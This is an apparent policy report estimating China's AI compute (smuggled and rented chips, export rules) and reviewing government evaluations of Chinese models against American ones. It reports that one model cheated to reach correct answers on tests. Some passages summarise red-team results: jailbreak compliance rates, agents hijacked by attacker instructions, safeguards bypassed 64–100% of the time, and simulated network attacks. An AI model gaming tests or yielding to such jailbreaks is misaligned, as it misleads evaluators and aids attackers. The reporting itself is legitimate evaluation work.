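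The forecast for 2027 depends heavily on how fast CXMT expands its production of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. If CXMT reached 30,000 six months late, Huawei would have far less Chinese memory for its 2027 chips at about the time its foreign stockpile ran out.

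## Estimating total computing capacity, including smuggled and rented chips

A year's chip output is only part of the compute that a country's companies can use. They also run chips they bought in earlier years, chips from abroad and chips that belong to somebody else. A national total therefore has four sources to add and one group of chips to subtract:

usable compute = domestic chips + legal imports + diverted chips + capacity rented abroad − retired and idle chips

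Analysts convert all of these chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A larger stock of chips can therefore provide less computing capacity than a smaller stock of a faster chip. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, equal to 224,000 H100s, and got 650,000 Ascend 910Cs from Huawei, equal to 499,000 H100s.

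Like total processing performance, H100-equivalents ignore memory, and Nvidia's H20 has unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, although it counts as about 15% of an H100 in the conversion. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore a better guide to how much training China can do than to how many users it can serve. Compute and the capacity to serve users can also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

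Official Chinese totals need converting too. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. The total equals about 800,000 H100s if the operations are 8-bit and 1.6 million if they are 16-bit. An American report that quoted the figure without stating the precision could be wrong by a factor of two.

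### A worked example

ChinaTalk estimates each source of compute separately, with a 90% range for each. Its figures run roughly to the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Low | Middle | High | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | 175,000 |
| Diverted chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 | 1,151,000 |
| Domestic chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 | 540,000 |
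| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Total | 1,749,000 | 2,842,000 | 4,815,000 | 3,066,000 |

Rented capacity contributes 39% of the uncertainty in the estimate of total capacity, and smuggled chips contribute 38%. Better data on legal imports would hardly help, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and already disclose most of what they sell. If Commerce has only a few analysts for this part of the report, they should work on smuggling and cloud rentals.

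ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million for the total, which is about what one gets by adding the four low values and the four high values separately. That range is probably too wide, because China would have 4.8 million only if all four quantities were near their upper limits at once. If the errors are independent, the 90% range is more like 2.2 million to 4 million.

The example also leaves out the last term in the formula, because ChinaTalk does not subtract worn-out chips. If 10% of the chips inside China had failed or stood idle, the total would fall by about 180,000. New chips can also be idle. Epoch AI notes that suppliers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, and that a cluster can take weeks or months to start running after the hardware arrives.

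A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two did not compare notes until they had finished, so the agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

Legal imports could become much less certain in 2026. ChinaTalk excludes Nvidia's H200, which BIS began to consider case by case in January. If the 879,000 chips that BIS approved were all H200s and all arrived, legal imports would nearly triple. But a licence does not prove delivery, and Nvidia stopped shipping after selling some of them, so Commerce would need to count the chips customers received.

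### Shares of world compute

China's share of the world's AI compute is about 5% if analysts count the chips its companies own, about 10% if they count the chips on its soil, and about 14% if they count the chips its companies can use.

The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers chips that Chinese customers owned at the end of 2025 but excludes smuggled and rented ones. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71%. Google alone held the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, far more than ChinaTalk's total for all of China. The 10% is based on where chips are located and comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which used customs records and domestic production to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

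ChinaTalk's figures help to explain the differences. It uses Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for the world:

| Chips counted as China's | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Legally acquired Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese companies' chips | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Plus diverted chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus capacity rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

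The last row includes some data centres that Chinese companies built abroad for their own use, so part of it may belong under ownership. It also includes chips that the host country would count in its own total. A table of world shares by user would have to subtract these chips from the totals for Malaysia or the United States, or the shares would add up to more than 100%.

US export rules also treat owning and renting differently. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company headquartered in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips, even at a site in another country. Before November 2026, the same company could generally rent those chips from a foreign owner. The rules therefore encouraged renting, which a count of chips by ownership would have missed.

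Older figures are hard to compare with these. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US share of computing power in known clusters at about 75% and China's at 15%. China's share of owned chips has fallen since then, according to Epoch AI, but comparing the 15% with the current 5% would exaggerate the fall, because the older figure covers known clusters and the newer one covers owned chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of Chinese clusters include only verified systems and are best read as lower bounds.

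Even one organisation's estimates can change when China's computing capacity has not. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 Epoch removed about a million H100-equivalents it had counted twice, roughly 5% of the world total. The error was about as large as everything Epoch then listed as Chinese-owned. Two weeks later, Epoch added smuggled chips to its figures for China. Whenever Commerce made a change like that, it would need to recalculate earlier years, or readers would mistake the change for Chinese growth.

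The China AI Power Report Act also calls for details of the five organisations in China with the most compute. No public ranking appears to exist. Epoch AI groups all Chinese customers together and leaves the breakdown for future work. Commerce would have to decide whether to attribute chips in a Huawei data centre to Huawei or to the customers who rent them, which could change the top five.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. A mid-2027 report using data from the end of 2025 would be two doublings behind.

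### Counting smuggled chips

Diverted chips usually leave the legal supply chain through an intermediary outside China and reach their users through resellers inside China. Analysts can try to count the chips at either the intermediaries or the resellers.

The think tank CNAS (2025) used evidence from inside China to estimate how many chips were smuggled there in 2024, including a search of three online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of around 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. That implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024, although sellers may exaggerate, and different sellers may advertise the same chips. CNAS's median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

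ChinaTalk built on this and added an estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. It had raised that figure by 30%, from 240,000, because of a single case in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips. ChinaTalk also counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, about a third of them were probably weaker A100s, which would make the 140,000 chips equivalent to around 103,000 H100s.

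Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines evidence from the exporting and receiving ends. On the export side, it lists allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody detected. The estimate depends heavily on the second adjustment, as a simplified calculation shows. If half of the alleged chips arrived, or 141,000, the true total would be 176,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, 564,000 if they had found 25%, and 1.4 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

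The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch AI bases its median of about 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but there is no strong reason to expect chip smuggling to be detected at similar rates. Epoch AI also gives the top of the range as 80% in its main text and 60% in a note. Using 60% in the simplified version would raise the low figure from 176,000 to 235,000.

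On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. This approach gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. Blending the two approaches gives a final estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined range is narrower than either of the two ranges it draws on, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. They may not be, because both estimates use some of the same cases, and reporters who found smuggled servers in Chinese markets may have seen ones that prosecutors later described. Legislators would be safer using a range of 200,000 to 2 million.

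If Epoch AI's smuggling estimate replaced ChinaTalk's in the worked example, smuggling would become the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of rentals. Epoch AI puts its estimate of 660,000 at roughly a third of China's compute, but that total leaves out rented chips. Adding the million rented chips that ChinaTalk estimates lowers the share to below a quarter. The bill does not specify which total Commerce should use when it reports the percentage of China's compute that came from diversion.

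#### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the front company's other orders went there too. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. By contrast, a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, but those chips are less than 1% of the alleged total.

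The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI cites a news report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the sites it catalogued. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s. They could be in China, in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not catalogue. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

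The company's ownership is also hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found multiple connected owners who may have ties to China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a *Fortune* commentary, reports that the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed's chips reached China, and puts the shipments Megaspeed facilitated at $7.5 billion or more. Shepardson and Freifeld report that US officials have accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. That accusation may matter a great deal for security, but it does not help estimate the number of chips.

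*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to its chips, a separate allegation from smuggling. If both allegations are true, the missing chips belong in the diverted total and some of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found belong in the rented total, so it would be wrong to count all 136,000 as smuggled.

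Trade records offer another way to look for diversion. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country treats goods in transit. Adding the missing $3.2 billion to the other cases may also count the same chips twice.

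### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, no hardware crosses China's border, so the rental doesn't appear in customs records. The cloud provider knows who pays, but it may not know who owns the customer or what the customer is doing. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

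ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents therefore depends on known projects and some guesswork. It covers data centres for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, where the biggest unknown is a ByteDance project in Malaysia. It then adds capacity in other regions from tender documents and news reports, and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The *Fortune* commentary cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, that remote access supplies a quarter of China's compute. With ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China, that would be about 605,000 H100-equivalents, at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

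Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Most of the communication in a training run is between chips in the same building, and the *Fortune* commentary reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a more serious obstacle than this delay. Analysts should also record how long a rental lasts, since 10,000 chips rented for three months provide a quarter as much computing as the same chips rented for a year.

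The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could reveal some of these rentals. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Commerce may need their help to explain its effects in an annual report.

The threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance is low. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so 12 million is about 760 H100s, or around 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centres, each just under the threshold, to rent as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster explains, which makes it harder to split a large rental into small ones.

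The rule applies both when an exporter first ships chips and when their use changes after delivery. Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports the transaction. Commerce could learn from these licence applications and reports where many of the chips are and who uses them.

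The main weakness is that the rule depends on what the exporter knows. A chip seller that does not know who rents from its customer may not apply for a licence, and Commerce would then get no data. The *Fortune* commentary also points out that the rule controls the hardware and not the renting. It calls on Congress to make cloud companies verify their customers, which would help with measurement as well as enforcement. The defence bill released on 8 December would require Commerce to license remote access itself.

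### Checking the total

Analysts can check the chip count against a data centre's electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone. An H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so a 100-megawatt site could run around 71,000 of them.

The calculation works only if the analyst knows which chips the data centre uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computing equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts and its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who assumed that the site used Nvidia's H100s would get at least 120,000, about 50% too many, because Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work.

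Satellite images can show whether a building is in use. In an August 2026 image, Epoch AI saw that one building at Horinger was complete and some of its cooling fans were moving. Moving fans mean that something inside is producing heat, but analysts cannot tell from them how hard the chips are working or who rents them. Analysts also cannot easily find chips in small facilities or ordinary data centres. Horinger has only about 4% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China, so checking the national total this way would take about 25 sites of that size.

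Procurement records can identify users that satellites miss. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for four Nvidia A100s that the state-owned China Academy of Information and Communications Technology awarded to the supplier Unigroup Guoxin. The United States has restricted exports of the A100 to China since October 2022, but the supplier could have imported these before then. Four A100s provide little more computing power than one H100. Private companies buy most of China's AI chips and rarely publish their contracts, so a total from public tenders would be far too low. C4ADS's September 2026 study covered only six months of government records and counted only chips named in them, so its count of diverted chips is a minimum.

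## Testing the rival's models

Computing capacity limits what a country's developers can build, but a government has to test their models to find out how good they are. In the United States, this testing is mainly CAISI's job. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI published at least six between September 2025 and September 2026.

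### Getting the model and setting up the tests

Open-weight models are the easiest to test. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on cloud servers they controlled. They repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results. Their scores matched Z.ai's, which suggested that the testers had set the model up properly.

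Testers who have a model's weights can use secret questions without showing them to the developer. They can also keep an exact copy of the model and test it again the next year, whereas a developer may change an online model without telling anyone. And they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as a hostile user might. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing this to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, so its results show only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts.

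Testers had less freedom with Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the model online on 16 July 2026, about eleven days before it planned to release the weights, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it in the meantime. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of cyber tests. UK AISI and CAISI therefore based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and the estimate has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Such delays are a bigger problem for urgent warnings than for an annual report, which can usually wait for the weights.

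CAISI reaches the closed American models through online services. To measure ability, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, since a model scores nothing on a hacking task it refuses, even if it could do the task. For the safety tests, it used the public versions.

Small differences in setup can change the results. CAISI gave each model the same agent (a program that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and the same token limits. It also used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics questions. GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

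### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.3

In its first evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, was furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less.

DeepSeek did even worse on security. Agents using its most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

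In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a "modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, but Kimi scored 51% on CVE-Bench and DeepSeek 37%, a larger gap than "modest" suggests. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship.

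CAISI (2026) published its next evaluation in May and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, meaning the best American models at any given time. It used nine benchmarks, including these seven:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
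| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| High school mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Combined score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 in science and beat it in mathematics, but it was far behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. The mathematics result is weak evidence of which model is better, because the test has only 30 questions and all three models got nearly all of them right.

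DeepSeek had become better value since the first evaluation. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI considered most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a much larger saving, with V4 Pro costing $0.28 a task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 $12.50. Both comparisons can be right, because GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap model and Opus 4.5 is an expensive one. Both also use the prices developers charge, which may be below cost. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state investors and subsidised compute.

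In July 2026 CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it. Z.ai had placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it weaker than the older Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, four points below Opus 4.6's result in May. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored 42%, 18 points below Opus 4.6. Leaked test questions might explain why the gap is smaller on the public test, or PortBench may test skills that GLM-5.2 lacks. Leaks can't explain every weak result, since Chinese models also do badly on CTF-Archive, which is public.

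GLM-5.2's security was better than that of earlier Chinese models. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it, but an automated system that kept inventing new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without a stated malicious purpose.

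Kimi K3 was even better at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it never wrote an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models did so in about half of the 41 tasks.

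Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September 2026 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model also cheated to get some of its correct answers, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A correct answer may therefore not mean that a model has the skill being tested, so testers need to read records of what it did.

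### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to complain that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The committee Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) gives his questions. CAISI's reports support the complaint about censorship. CAISI published results on CCP narratives in September and December 2025, but included none in its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

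Khanna also cited press reports that the White House had removed two CAISI leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, and that CAISI had been blocked from publishing some assessments. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 assessment on 17 September, but it was about cyber capabilities.

Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI is supposed to look for foreign influence in Chinese models. An administration can ignore the plan more easily than it could ignore a law such as the proposed China AI Power Report Act.

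### Calculating the gap in months

A capability gap in months is the time between the release of the rival's best model and the release of the first domestic model that was equally good. To compare models that took different tests, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, then chooses the values that best fit all the results. The model's chance of solving the task is:

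chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

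The calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro has three steps:

1. Take its score, 800, and its release date, April 2026.
2. Find the first American model that performed about as well, which was GPT-5, from August 2025.
3. Subtract the dates to get eight months.

The margin of error on DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, makes only a small difference. If GPT-5 scored 800 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, the American frontier rose by about 33 points a month, so 28 points is less than a month of progress.

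The choice of tests matters a lot. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put the lag at eight months, partly because it included tests that DeepSeek had left out. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look bad. Commerce should do the same for an annual report and publish the list before testing starts.

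Changing the tests can also make the gap appear to move. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a gap of six months. But the July tests left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 33 points below GPT-5.5. On seven of the eight tests that both Chinese models took, their scores were within about two points of each other. Some of the apparent two-month narrowing may therefore come from dropping a test that Chinese models did poorly on. Commerce could check by recalculating DeepSeek's gap with the July tests.

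The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison, and is smallest on the day of a new Chinese release. In mid-June 2026, just before GLM-5.2 came out, DeepSeek V4 Pro was only as good as an American model that was by then ten months old. An annual report would be more useful if it gave the average gap over the year as well as the gap at the latest release.

#### Models that testers cannot see

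Release dates also differ from the dates when developers first had the models. American companies test their models privately before release, and the government may delay release further. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. If they had lasted a year, measuring the gap using only public models would have made America look weaker than it was.

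Chinese developers may have better unreleased models as well. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American testers would see only the weaker ones and overestimate the gap. Intelligence agencies might learn something about the restricted models but would find it hard to run the same tests on them.

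### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Comparison | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | US and China, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | US and China, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | US and China, cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Closed and open-weight, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
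| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

UK AISI and Epoch AI compare closed models with open-weight ones, while CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones. The results are similar as long as the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. They would diverge if an American company released the best open-weight model, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

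UK AISI's headline range combines different types of test. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models that were four months older. On the long network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new, so DeepSeek's gap on that test was more than seven months, which is outside that range.

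The Epoch AI estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It puts GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, level with the frontier of January or February. But CAISI had already put the older GLM-5.2 level with a February model. Together, the two results imply that GLM-5.3 is hardly any better than its predecessor, which is hard to believe because Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Epoch AI and CAISI probably use different sets of cyber tests, which would explain the discrepancy.

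The House Homeland Security Committee argues that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. It cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. That would put the gap at about four months for this skill. The committee and Epoch AI could both be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at exploits and weaker at other cyber tasks.

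Other figures in the debate are harder to compare. Khanna's letter mentions experts who think China is three to six months behind overall. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might reach nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, but a small difference in performance can correspond to a long delay. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests in May, even though CAISI put it eight months behind overall.

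### Distillation

Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret, because training on a stronger model's answers can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities obtained this way.

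The evidence about individual models is weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Similar answers alone would not prove that Z.ai copied those models, since the internet contains a lot of text from American models and developers may train on it unintentionally.

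The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at exploits. This is possible because American models refuse many requests for exploits, which leaves fewer examples to train on. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber training.

Whether a Chinese model learned an ability from an American one makes no difference to a bank defending itself against hackers, but it matters more for forecasting the next few years. A country that stays only six months behind mainly by copying would struggle to take the lead, and could fall further behind if American companies blocked the copying. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation and export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the gap grows, it will be hard to tell which of them caused it.

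### Estimating training compute

To estimate a model's training compute, which the China AI Power Report Act would make Commerce report, analysts usually start with this approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights the model uses to process each token. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the model.

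Suppose a Chinese model had 40 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 52 days on 2,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed.

Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but usually only the developer knows the number of training tokens. If the developer used 30 trillion tokens, the estimate would be half what it should be. The formula also leaves out failed experiments and the compute that an American company spent on any model the developer distilled. A distilled model can therefore look very efficient, and Commerce should not treat its training compute as all the compute needed to develop those abilities from scratch.

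### Cyber, biology and AI research

Testers already have good methods for the bill's item on cyberattacks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it initial access. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Adding both would give Congress a better idea of the danger to a bank or power company.

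Assessing biology capabilities requires different tests from the ones CAISI has published. Its biology benchmark for GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions could look more dangerous than one that gave a few accurate instructions. Specialists could grade the answers, or testers could compare how well beginners planned harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Commerce could publish an overall rating and put the questions and answers in the classified annex.

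CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 did not include a direct test of AI research. PortBench comes closest, because research involves a lot of programming, but a good programmer may be bad at choosing experiments. Testers could give the model an unpublished research problem with a fixed amount of compute and time, then compare its result with that of human researchers under the same limits. To measure how much a model speeds up research, they could compare how long two similar groups of researchers take on the same problem, one with the model and one without. If the group with the model took six weeks and the other took nine, the model would have cut the time by a third.

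The bill covers models that "substantially" speed up AI research but does not define the word, so Commerce would have to decide whether a one-third reduction was enough. It should choose the threshold before seeing the results and keep it the same each year.

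## Measuring research, money and use, civilian and military

Model tests measure what Chinese developers have already built. To judge what they might build next, and how much people use the existing systems, analysts also count papers, patents, researchers, money, downloads and robots. These numbers are easier to find than chip yields but easier to misread.

### Papers and patents

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University, has the most convenient research figures:

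| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 30% | 52% |

Stanford HAI's figures understate the Chinese and American shares of papers because it could not assign 39% of papers to any country. If the unassigned papers are divided among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share is about 29% and America's about 12%. The American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, but the unassigned share jumped that year, so some of the fall may come from poorer records. The figures also cover only papers in English, so they probably undercount China's.

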